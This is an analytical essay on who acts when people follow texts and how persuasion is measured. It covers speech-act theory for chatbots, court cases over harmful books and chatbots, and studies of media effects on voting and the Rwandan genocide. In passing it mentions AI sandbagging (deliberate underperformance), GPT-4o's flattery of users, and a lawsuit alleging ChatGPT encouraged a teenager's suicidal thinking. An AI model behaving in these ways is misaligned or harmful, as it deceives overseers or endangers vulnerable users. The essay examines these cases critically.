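A speaker who gives instructions leaves the aim to the hearer but chooses the method. Someone who follows a recipe has decided what to cook, but trusts the recipe about the oven temperature. The hearer usually has less control over the method than it seems, because people follow instructions when they do not know enough to check them.

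In practice these kinds of influence overlap. A doctor's recommendation is persuasion in form, but a frightened patient may treat it as an order. Instructions that recommend one brand of paint at every step may include some persuasion, or some manipulation if the manufacturer is secretly paying the writer. Threats are harder to classify. Austin accepted that one can persuade someone by gently swinging a big stick. The threat does give its target a reason to comply, and the target can examine that reason, but will be beaten for rejecting it. "Coercion" is a better word for this, and "persuasion" is best kept for reasons that the hearer can safely reject.

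### Free choices in large numbers

Even when each person decides freely, the number who decide one way can be quite predictable, and a speaker can change it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic invites 10,000 people to a free eye test. If it sends only the invitation, 30% come. If it adds a friendly reminder letter, 33% come, which is 300 more people. For any one person, the letter hardly helps with prediction. The best guess is that the person will stay at home, and this guess is right 70% of the time without the letter and 67% of the time with it. The total is much easier to predict. If the 10,000 people decide independently, each with a 33% chance of coming, the standard deviation of the total is

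√(10,000 × 0.33 × 0.67) ≈ 47

so attendance will usually fall within about 100 of 3,300. The clinic can be fairly confident that its letter will raise attendance, although it has no idea whose mind the letter will change. (If people decide together, for instance because neighbours share lifts, the total will vary more.)

Nobody in this example has lost any freedom. A person who reads the letter, remembers the appointment and goes has acted for a good reason, and other people in similar circumstances have similar reasons. Feinberg's point that behaviour can be both voluntary and expectable applies here to a whole population. The accordion effect also applies more easily to a population than to an individual. The clinic can truthfully say that it raised attendance, but not that it got Mrs Jones to come, since she might have come anyway. Researchers have looked for a similar aggregate effect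 by testing whether a conversation with an AI system makes people more likely to sign a petition.

### Power and four tests of influence

In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a definition of power that fits both the single hearer and the crowd. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

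power = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A intervenes, and *p*₂ is the probability without A's intervention. The clinic's letter scores 0.33 − 0.30, or 0.03. Dahl also compared a man on a street corner, who commands all the cars to drive on the right, with a police officer who directs traffic to turn at a junction where it normally goes straight on. The drivers do what both say, but the man on the corner has no power over them, because American drivers keep to the right anyway.

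Power also depends on the action. A general may score close to 1 for getting soldiers to attack a hill and close to 0 for getting them to enjoy opera. The subtraction alone also does not distinguish power from accident. If a misprint in a restaurant critic's review sends fifty diners to the wrong street, they do something they would not otherwise have done, but the critic has hardly exercised power over them.

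Dahl's definition and the earlier cases suggest four tests of whether a text gives its source a meaningful influence over what people do:

1. The outcome depends on the text. Without it, people would have acted differently, or fewer of them would have acted in that way.
2. The source can steer towards a chosen outcome. The critic with the misprint could not. Nor could the nephew in an example from *Novus Actus and Beyond*, who suggests that his rich uncle take a cruise in the hope that the ship will sink. It does sink, and the uncle would not have been on board without the suggestion, but the nephew had no influence over the ship.
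3. The source can correct course. A general who learns that the attack has stalled can send new orders, and a crime boss who hears that his rival survived can write again. The author of a manual may have to wait years for a second edition.
4. The stakes are more than trivial. Asking someone at dinner to pass the salt meets all the other conditions, and if the salt goes to the wrong person, one can ask again.

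These are matters of degree, and a source can have serious influence without doing well on all of them. The man who lied about the ice could not call the skater back once she had fallen through, but she still drowned because of his lie. The ability to correct course matters most for long projects, in which something nearly always goes wrong. It allows the boss to run an organisation from his cell, which he could not do with a single letter, however well written, because it would soon be out of date.

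Davidson's account of action requires an actor to have intentions. None of the four tests requires this of the source, so a source could pass all four and still not be an actor on his account.

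## Who acts when a reader follows a text

A cookbook can change what a household eats for decades, but the book does not act. If a recipe gives the wrong oven temperature, the cook can blame the author, who chose the number, or perhaps the publisher, who did not check it.

A chatbot's recipe is harder to classify than a book's. The chatbot may have no more intentions than the book does, but no person chose the recipe's wording, and usually nobody at the company that built the chatbot has read it. So either the chatbot is something like an author or the recipe has no author. Philosophers have mostly approached this problem by asking whether language models can perform speech acts of the kind Austin called illocutionary, such as asserting, ordering and warning.

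### The case that language models cannot speak

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that they cannot:

1. A speaker must be able to perform speech acts.
2. Performing a speech act requires intentions.
3. Language models have no intentions.
4. Therefore, language models are not speakers.

The second premise follows from Davidson's view that every action is intentional under some description, so most of the dispute is about the third. Gubelmann defends it by imagining that someone asks ChatGPT how to hunt deer and gets useless advice. If a person had given that advice, we could ask whether they had made a mistake or were trying to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks this question makes no sense for ChatGPT, which can only function or malfunction. Drawing on Kant, he argues that a watch has only the purpose its maker gave it, whereas even a single-celled organism works to keep itself alive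 and so has a goal of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, likewise conclude that language models do not meet the conditions for autonomous agency.

The deer test is less decisive than it looks, because safety researchers ask this kind of question about language models. They distinguish a model that cannot pass a test from one that underperforms on purpose, which they call "sandbagging". Gubelmann could reply that the purpose must be the model's own, not one imposed by its developers. But a soldier who attacks a hill on a general's orders is still acting, although the goal came from someone else. Every agent we have known so far may have been alive, but this does not show that an agent has to be. Gubelmann allows that current models might be the first small steps towards non-biological agents.

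Rosen and Dale (2024), in *LLMs Don't "Do Things with Words"*, base their argument on how language models learn. Children learn to talk largely to get things, such as food or attention, so their intentions come before their skill with words. Rosen and Dale see nothing in a model's training that would teach it to use language intentionally, and they think anyone who claims otherwise needs extraordinary evidence.

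Rosen and Dale also ran an experiment using 179 comments from Reddit communities about *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and dogs, along with 4,045 human replies and 537 replies written by GPT-3.5. They estimated how much of each comment's meaning could be recovered from the reply. The model's replies stayed closer to the original comment. After adjusting for length, community and other factors, the gap was 2.71 bits of information, or about 37% of the total for a typical comment. Rosen and Dale playfully describe this as the amount that human intention adds. But the experiment assumes that the model has no intentions, so it cannot provide evidence for that assumption. One of the paper's reviewers also pointed out that people may simply be more likely to reply on Reddit when they have something new to say.

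The argument from training is stronger than the experiment but also inconclusive, because what a process rewards does not fully determine what it produces. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it produced people who want to learn the cello. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe research that found states inside language models that represent a task, such as translating a word into Spanish or finding its opposite. Researchers could start or interrupt the task by changing these states, which suggests that the states guide behaviour somewhat as intentions do. This evidence is modest, since a state that represents "find the opposite" is very different from an intention to warn somebody. But developers now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, so "predicting the next word" no longer fully describes what the training rewards.

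*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* avoids this dispute by leaving open whether models have intentions of any kind. Its author, Tiehen, denies only that they can have intentions about other minds. On an influential account, someone who asserts that it is raining intends the hearer to believe it, and to do so partly because the hearer recognises this intention. The speaker therefore needs some grasp of what beliefs are. Tiehen holds that we understand beliefs through their causes and effects. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he also holds that no system can learn about causes from correlations alone.

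His example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a day when the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because a drought leads people to pray and tends to end in rain. A system with only the dates of prayers and rainfall could not distinguish this explanation from the theory that prayer brings rain.

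A language model has more than the dates, though. Its training text may include the economists' explanation, along with reports of many experiments in which people changed one thing to see what happened to another. People disagree about whether learning from such reports amounts to understanding causes, and Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial. Models also do fairly well on standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, which Tiehen attributes to a different mechanism from the human one. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that human adults often use cruder shortcuts in conversation. If so, Tiehen's standard for assertion might exclude a lot of ordinary talk.

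### Proxies, pretence and toddlers

Williams and Bayne think these objections are serious, but that it would be wrong to dismiss the fact that chatbots seem to assert things. Developers train chatbots to give accurate information. A chatbot can also defend or explain a statement, or withdraw it when a user points out an error. People complain when a chatbot invents a fact in answer to a question but not when it does so in a short story, which suggests they think it presents its answers as true.

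One way to reconcile the two sides is to say that chatbots speak for somebody else. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl says the words, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. This account works for some chatbots. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that machines can perform speech acts under certain conditions, and they discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department endorses the fines in advance, so the system can speak for it. But when a student asks a general-purpose chatbot about the French Revolution, nobody has endorsed the answer, and it is hard to say whose assertion it would be.

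Others treat the conversation as a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, much as a cardboard box can stand for a fire engine. Williams and Bayne reply that this puts chatbots on the same level as pocket calculators, when chatbots seem substantially closer to human speakers.

Williams and Bayne prefer to compare chatbots to toddlers. If a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", she is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may barely understand the word and probably isn't thinking about her parent's beliefs. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion". They suggest that a chatbot is also a proto-asserter, though it may understand the norms of assertion better than a toddler does and has less at stake. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose work they discuss, argue that genuine speakers must be open to sanction, which means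 that losing credibility must be bad for them. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints responds to criticism, but it loses nothing by being wrong. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of current chatbots.

Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can come in degrees. Promising, for example, seems to be all or nothing, because afterwards someone either owes something or doesn't. I think the two views are less opposed than they seem, since the ability to assert could develop gradually even if each assertion is all or nothing.

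The comparison with toddlers also leaves a practical problem, because parents can answer for a toddler's mistakes, but there may be no one to answer for a chatbot's. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that describing a chatbot as asserting or promising implies that someone has taken on a commitment. He argues that treating chatbots as proxies does not always identify who that is. We can then either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them. This dilemma is less pressing for compensation than for blame. The law can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without deciding whether the dog meant it, and could treat a chatbot's owner similarly.

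### Setting intention aside

Some researchers study what AI text does without first settling whether anyone or anything meant it. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, classify a system's outputs as illocutionary acts and the resulting harms as perlocutionary effects. They class a sentence claiming that gay men are not very masculine as stereotyping, because it treats the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else. They consider the sentence's effects separately, such as reinforcing a social hierarchy, changing a reader's beliefs or making someone feel hurt. This separation helps with measurement because a team can count stereotyping sentences without knowing how many readers each one affected.

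One objection is that Corvi and colleagues define illocution by its purpose, and a purpose seems to require someone who has it. A defender could reply that words have conventional uses. If the wind carries a sign reading "Danger: thin ice" to another lake, nobody is warning the skaters there, but they can recognise the words as a warning and turn back. This reply is good enough for classifying sentences and studying their effects, but not for deciding who is to blame if the ice was safe and the skaters missed their race because they turned back.

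Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes the related view that we do not need to attribute a speaker's intentions to language models to explain how they help people coordinate and find things out. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, also thinks that theories built around human speakers fit these systems badly. He adds that users have to supply the context that makes an exchange meaningful.

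The French sociologist Bruno Latour used a more general term, "actant", for anything, human or not, that affects what happens. A speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it, though it has no intentions and somebody else decided to put it there. An actant need not originate an action. Latour doubted that anybody is the sole source of what they do, and preferred to trace how people and things produce a result together. Nickel borrows the term when he calls machines "speech actants to a substantial degree", but he holds that the ultimate responsibility for their speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

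In this sense both books and chatbots are actants. The term is useful because it lets us say that a text matters without claiming that it has a mind. But it applies equally to the speed bump, the driver and the council that ordered the bump, so it doesn't distinguish the council as the only one a driver can complain to about a damaged car.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. According to If Anyone Builds It, the reaction surprised several OpenAI researchers. GPT-4o had clearly influenced these users, since they would not have campaigned for a model they had never talked to.

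Yudkowsky and Soares offer no study of the model's internal workings to support their view that it only flattered people by reflex. It is safer to say that nobody has shown that it aimed to win supporters. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people could make many users strongly attached to it, even if nothing in the model represents a campaign to win supporters.

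Gubelmann's position applies easily to this case, since the users acted and the model functioned as its training had shaped it. Williams and Bayne could add that the model proto-asserted many things, such as that a user's business plan was brilliant, but that is different from asking anyone to write to OpenAI. Treating the model as OpenAI's proxy works badly, because the users were campaigning against OpenAI's own decision. The company had intentionally trained a model that people would like, and one could stretch the description of that action to include causing the attachment, but not organising the protest.

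The campaign is best understood as an effect of GPT-4o rather than an action by the model, although no particular reply seems to have caused the campaign. Users' attachment built up over months of conversation, and the protest began when the conversations stopped. Fans of *Star Trek* similarly wrote to the television network NBC in large numbers in the late 1960s to save the series, and nobody concluded that the series had acted. Unlike a television programme, GPT-4o replied to each person individually, which may have made the attachment stronger. But stronger attachment is not evidence that the model aimed to cause a protest. Such evidence might be that it had repeatedly urged users to protest and had changed its approach when they were reluctant.

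### Books and chatbots in American courts

Courts have to decide who pays for an injury even if philosophers disagree about who acted. In the United States, the answer depends partly on whether a text counts as speech, which the First Amendment protects, or as a product. A company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the company was careful.

In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when deciding which wild mushrooms to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, claiming that the book was a defective product and that the publisher had been negligent. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no general duty to check an author's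 facts. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They also remarked that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. The court did not base its ruling on causation, and the ruling concerned only the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book.

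*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a manual on contract killing. A man who had bought it murdered three people in 1993, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting him. A trial judge dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision and allowed the claim to go to trial. For the sake of argument, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the manual and that it had assisted this one. The appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect intentional help with a crime. The murderer's free choice did not defeat the claim either, since aiding and abetting always involves another person who chooses to commit the crime. The parties settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether Paladin was liable or whether the facts it had conceded were true.

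The publisher in *Winter* had printed an author's mistake, while the publisher in *Rice* conceded that it had meant to help criminals. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because there may be no author who made the mistake and nobody who intended the particular words. The recent lawsuits therefore focus on how companies designed their systems.

Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* against the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, had drawn him into a harmful dependence, and that the company had released the app without adequate protection for children. In May 2025, the federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, though she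 allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

A judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not find that the app had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

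Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help, and that he had misused it. At that point, no court had ruled on causation, on whether ChatGPT's replies were protected speech, or on whether ChatGPT was a product. Conway's ruling does not bind a California court on any of these questions.

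Causation is likely to be hard to prove in such cases, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ends other people's liability, with some exceptions. Under Hart and Honoré's test, however, a distressed child's choice may not be free or informed enough to break the causal chain.

### How responsibility may divide

Suppose that a company makes an app for walkers using another company's language model. A member of a walking club asks the app about a wild plant, and it wrongly replies that the leaves are safe to eat. She prints the reply in the club's newsletter, and another member reads it, eats the leaves and falls ill. The company that trained the model is the developer, the app company is the deployer, the woman who asked is the user and the man who fell ill is the reader. (In many conversations the user and the reader are the same person, and in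 both chatbot lawsuits the main defendant had built the model as well as the product.)

The developer did not choose the sentence about the leaves and could not have checked every reply in advance, but it could have tested how often the model makes dangerous mistakes about plants and told the app company. It is therefore responsible mainly for faults that it could foresee and reduce. Its position is a little like that of the publisher in *Winter*, which had not written the false information, but the developer also built the model that wrote the text.

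The deployer knew people would use the app outdoors, perhaps while holding the plant. It could have blocked questions about eating wild plants or added a warning. It also presented the replies as its own service, which makes the proxy view more plausible here than for a general-purpose chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after a chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

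The user became something like an author when she printed the reply. Her readers knew her and probably assumed she had checked it. If she had asked only for herself, she would have been another victim of the mistake. A user who deliberately coaxes a false or dangerous answer out of a chatbot and then circulates it bears much more of the blame, because that user intends the harm.

The man who ate the leaves chose to do so, but he did not know they were poisonous. He would bear more of the responsibility if he had ignored advice in the newsletter to check with an expert, and more still if he had known the leaves were poisonous and fed them to somebody else.

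These shares need not add up to a fixed total. In *Rice*, the murderer was fully responsible for the killings, but the relatives could still sue the publisher. People can also contribute to an injury without being at fault. If the mistake was extremely rare, the developer tested carefully, the deployer included a clear warning and the user passed it on, the illness might be nobody's fault. A legislature could still require one of the companies to pay for it, for instance because it profits from the app and can insure against such accidents.

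The model itself bears none of this responsibility. It has no money to pay compensation, and if Butlin and Viebahn are right, losing its credibility would not be bad for it. A future system might bear some responsibility if it had interests of its own and could answer for what it wrote. Even then, its share would not automatically reduce anyone else's, just as an employee's fault does not always excuse the employer.

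## How persuasion is measured, and what newspapers, radio and television have achieved

Researchers can measure how much a text changes what people do without first deciding who is responsible for the change. The simplest measure is the change in behaviour, such as the three-percentage-point rise in attendance produced by the clinic's reminder letter. That figure is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how many people read the letter and how many would have come anyway.

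### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, a 2007 study of television and voting, used a measure that corrects for both problems. They called it the persuasion rate, and it is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and were not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, later used it to compare research on voters, shoppers and donors. They write it as

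*f* = 100 × (*yT* − *yC*)/(*eT* − *eC*) × 1/(1 − *y0*)

where T is the treatment group, whom somebody tries to reach with the message, and C is the control group. The symbols mean:

- *f*: the persuasion rate, in per cent
- *yT* and *yC*: the share of each group who do the thing in question, such as voting
- *eT* and *eC*: the share of each group who receive the message
- *y0*: the share who would do it if nobody received the message

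The derivation starts with the share *y0* of each group that would act without the message. Of the remaining 1 − *y0*, a share *e* receive the message, and a fraction *f* of those people act because of it, so *y* = *y0* + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y0*). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for *f* gives the persuasion rate. This assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well in both groups. Researchers usually cannot observe *y0*, so they use *yC* instead, which is reasonable if few people in the control group received the message or if its effect was small.

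In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of the treatment group receives it and 80% of people would have voted anyway. This means only 2% of the group both receive the mailing and would not otherwise have voted. Since 1% of the group change their behaviour, the persuasion rate is 50%.

Harold Gosnell's study of voter registration, published in 1926, is a simple real case. He gave 3,000 people a card reminding them to register and gave no card to another 2,700. In the group without the card 33% registered, compared with 42% in the group with it. If everyone in the first group read the card and nobody in the second did, the rate is

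100 × (0.42 − 0.33)/1 × 1/(1 − 0.33) = 13.4%

If some people threw the card away unread, the rate among its actual readers was higher.

Exposure makes a much bigger difference in an experiment that Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran on 29,380 voters in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1998. Canvassers called at randomly chosen homes to encourage people to vote. Turnout was 44.8% in the control group and 47.2% in the treatment group, but the canvassers managed to contact only 27% of the households on their list. The persuasion rate is therefore

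100 × (0.472 − 0.448)/0.27 × 1/(1 − 0.448) ≈ 16.1%

DellaVigna and Gentzkow report 15.6%, presumably because they used unrounded figures. If we assumed that the canvassers had reached every household, we would get only 4.3%.

Gerber and Green also mailed voters one to three cards with the same content, and the persuasion rate was just 1.0%. Part of the gap between mail and canvassing may come from how exposure is counted. The canvassing figure covers only households that the canvassers contacted, whereas researchers rarely know who reads a mailing, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow generally assume in such cases that everybody does. But even if only a quarter of the voters read the cards, the rate among readers would be about 4%, still far below the rate for a visit.

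DellaVigna and Gentzkow's persuasion rate counts messages that inform people along with messages that work in other ways, so a high rate can reflect manipulation as well as persuasion by good reasons. The rate also requires a yes-or-no behaviour such as voting, while many experiments on AI chatbots report how far opinions move along a scale.

### Fox News arrives on cable

The Fox News Channel began broadcasting in October 1996, with coverage well to the right of the other main American television news. Its viewers were more Republican than average, but they may have been Republicans before they started watching. DellaVigna and Kaplan avoided this problem by comparing towns instead of viewers. By November 2000, cable companies offered the channel in about 20% of the towns in the study, and which towns had it depended partly on when each company had signed with Fox. AT&T Broadband, which had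 bought one of the first companies to sign, offered it in 32.5% of its towns, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed late.

Using data from 9,256 towns, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. They made the same comparison for elections before the channel existed and found no difference, which is good evidence that the towns were not already drifting towards the Republicans. However, an earlier draft of the paper reported no effect, so the estimate seems sensitive to the data or the method.

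To turn these votes into a persuasion rate, DellaVigna and Kaplan needed to know how many people watched Fox News, and their data had two measures of this. In one sample, 16.6% of people recalled watching the channel in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least one full half-hour block in a diary. With the broader measure, the channel convinced 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, and with the narrower one, 11 to 28%. The estimated number of extra votes is the same in both cases, so a smaller audience implies a higher persuasion rate.

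Some of these people probably did not change their minds. Turnout also rose where Fox News arrived, particularly in Democratic-leaning districts, which suggests the channel got some conservatives to vote who would otherwise have stayed home. Since the channel was available in only about 35% of households, its national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or roughly 200,000 votes. The shift was small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

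### Free newspapers in Virginia

A newspaper experiment allows a more direct test, because researchers can randomly choose who receives the paper. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter?*, identified 3,347 households in a Virginia county that took neither the liberal *Washington Post* nor the conservative *Washington Times*. About a month before the November 2005 election for governor, they gave some households a free ten-week subscription to the *Post*, gave others the *Times*, and left the rest as a control group. They reached 1,081 people for a second interview after the election.

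Among those who said they had voted, the *Post* raised support for the Democratic candidate by 11.2 points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow convert this into a persuasion rate of 20%. The *Times* also seemed to raise the Democrat's support by 7.4 points, although it had endorsed his opponent. Neither paper had a detectable effect on readers' opinions about national politics, their knowledge of the news or their turnout that year.

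One explanation Gerber and colleagues offer is that readers responded to the autumn's events more than to either paper's slant. The news was bad for Republicans, and both papers reported it, including deaths in the Iraq war and the investigation into who had revealed a CIA officer's identity. Readers scored no better on questions about the news, which does not fit this explanation well, but people often revise their opinion of a politician and then forget the facts that caused it.

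I don't put much weight on the 20% figure. The standard error on the 11.2 points is 4.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, and the figure for the *Times* is compatible with no effect. The sample was also unusual because it included only people who had not been taking either paper, and they reported their own votes.

Other research suggests that newspapers influence whether people vote more reliably than how they vote. Using American data from 1868 to 1940, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that an additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.8 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 5.1%, but that partisan papers had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote. Television reduced turnout in congressional elections as it spread across the United States in the 1950s, largely because people gave up their local newspapers for it and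 knew less about local politics.

### The one independent channel in Russia

Before Russia's parliamentary elections of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and the other major networks all strongly supported the government's party. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas that could receive NTV with similar areas that could not. It estimates that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

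These shifts are much larger than the half-point for Fox News, partly because many more people watched NTV. In the survey that Enikolopov and colleagues used, 73% of people could receive NTV and 61% watched it. The effect per viewer may have differed less. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated a persuasion rate of 10.2% for NTV, close to their 11.6% for Fox News, but they used an early draft of the NTV study in which the effect on the opposition vote was only 2.2 points. The 10.2% figure is therefore out of date, and the two channels' persuasion rates may not be so similar.

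### Hate radio in Rwanda

One estimate concerns Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded in 1993. In the genocide of April to July 1994, militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. During the killings, RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people.

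Rwanda is very hilly, and hills can block radio signals, so villages in the same commune, a local administrative district, had better or worse reception largely by chance. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared such villages to study a station that had incited genocide. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 509,000 in all. Participation was 12 to 13% higher when the share of a village with reception was one standard deviation higher, or about 23 percentage points. He found no such effect for another station, which had not incited genocide.

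He estimated from these results that RTLM caused about 10% of participation in the genocide, or some 51,000 of the people prosecuted. The station added about 6,000 participants in militia violence in villages that could receive it, and another 16,000 as its effect spread to neighbouring villages. This fits other evidence that the broadcasts influenced a small number of local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

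RTLM went beyond persuasion in the strict sense. It warned of an invented Tutsi conspiracy, told listeners that the authorities would not punish killers, and conveyed the threat that Hutus who refused to take part would be treated as enemies. The militias and army did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so a listener could take part out of fear without coming to hate anyone.

No data exist on who listened to RTLM, so Yanagizawa-Drott could not calculate a persuasion rate. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that this gap is also a serious problem for the 10% estimate. People in rural Zambia and Kenya took their radios to the fields, and Rwandans visited neighbours to listen. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.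 Danning also tested whether reception helped predict prosecutions in villages he had held back from the calculation. Given two random villages, his model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact figure than on whether RTLM had any effect. Random mistakes about who listened usually make an effect look smaller than it is, though systematic mistakes could exaggerate it. The prediction test is also hard to pass, because something that caused a tenth of the violence may not improve predictions much when villages differ in so many other ways.

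Danning also cites Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. But reception was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and where Tutsi rebels arrived first and stopped the genocide. A comparison between communes could miss a real effect unless it fully corrected for these differences, so Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune.

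The political scientist Scott Straus rejects a much stronger claim, that hate radio drove the genocide. He doubts that RTLM directly caused the violence to break out across the country or mobilised most of the participants. According to Danning, Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them, and he noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), he still accepts that the station had "marginal and conditional effects" and instigated some attacks, particularly around the capital. This is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, because if RTLM caused 10% of participation, the other 90% would have happened without it.

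### Minimal effects

Older research found that the media hardly change anyone's vote. In the 1940s, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues questioned the same American voters repeatedly during a presidential campaign. After months of political messages, most people were more convinced of the views they had started with. Very few switched parties, and those more exposed to the campaign were, if anything, less likely to switch. Joseph Klapper reviewed this and similar research in 1960 and concluded that mass communication is more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them. This idea of "minimal effects" dominated the field for decades.

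Surveys of this kind cannot show what voters would have thought without a campaign, and they can miss the effects of two campaigns that cancelled each other out. Experiments that choose at random which voters to contact avoid both problems, since a rival campaign does not know which voters were contacted and cannot aim its reply at them.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 40 existing field experiments on real American campaigns and nine new ones that they ran in 2015 and 2016 with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. The evidence is strongest for mail, phone calls and visits, and thinner for television and online advertising.

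Contact from campaigns often did change voters' preferences when it came many months before an election and researchers measured the results immediately. The change had usually faded by election day, and the same methods had no effect, even briefly, when campaigns used them close to the vote. Campaigns had lasting success in a few general elections where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side spent heavily on finding voters it might persuade.

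Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election already know each candidate's party, and by the end of the campaign they have heard most of the arguments they care to remember, so a leaflet can add very little. The two researchers expected campaigns to have more effect where voters have no party label to guide them, and they found meaningful effects in primary elections, where the candidates belong to the same party, and in votes on ballot measures.

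### Why the results differ

The experiments with large persuasion rates often measured behaviour that is easier to change than a choice between candidates, such as turnout. Many people who don't vote have nothing against voting, so a canvasser only needs to remind or encourage them. Getting a committed Democrat to vote Republican means overcoming a preference they may have held for decades. Kalla and Broockman agree that campaigns can raise turnout, and their result of zero for candidate choice does not conflict with the 15.6% for turnout in New Haven.

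How familiar people already are with a product or party also matters. The economist Daniel Ackerberg studied television advertising for a new yogurt, Yoplait 150. For households with little experience of the yogurt, seeing one more commercial a week had the same effect on purchases as a price cut of 10 cents. For households that already knew it, the effect was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Russian voters in 1999 were more like the inexperienced households, because the government's party, Unity, was only a few months old. NTV had its greatest influence on people who knew little about politics. In Enikolopov and colleagues' survey, 11% of those who stated an intention planned to vote for Unity, but 28% of those who reported their vote afterwards said they had chosen it. Many voters were evidently still making up their minds when they were first asked.

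A message also has more effect when its audience hears little else. NTV was the only national channel criticising the government's party, and its effect was largest among people who used few other sources. In rural Rwanda, where few people could read newspapers, radio was the main source of news, and the government encouraged what RTLM called for. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, where it faced more competition. Brian Knight and Chun-Fang Chiang found that newspaper endorsements influenced American voters only when a paper backed a candidate it would not normally have supported, presumably because readers learned nothing from a predictable endorsement.

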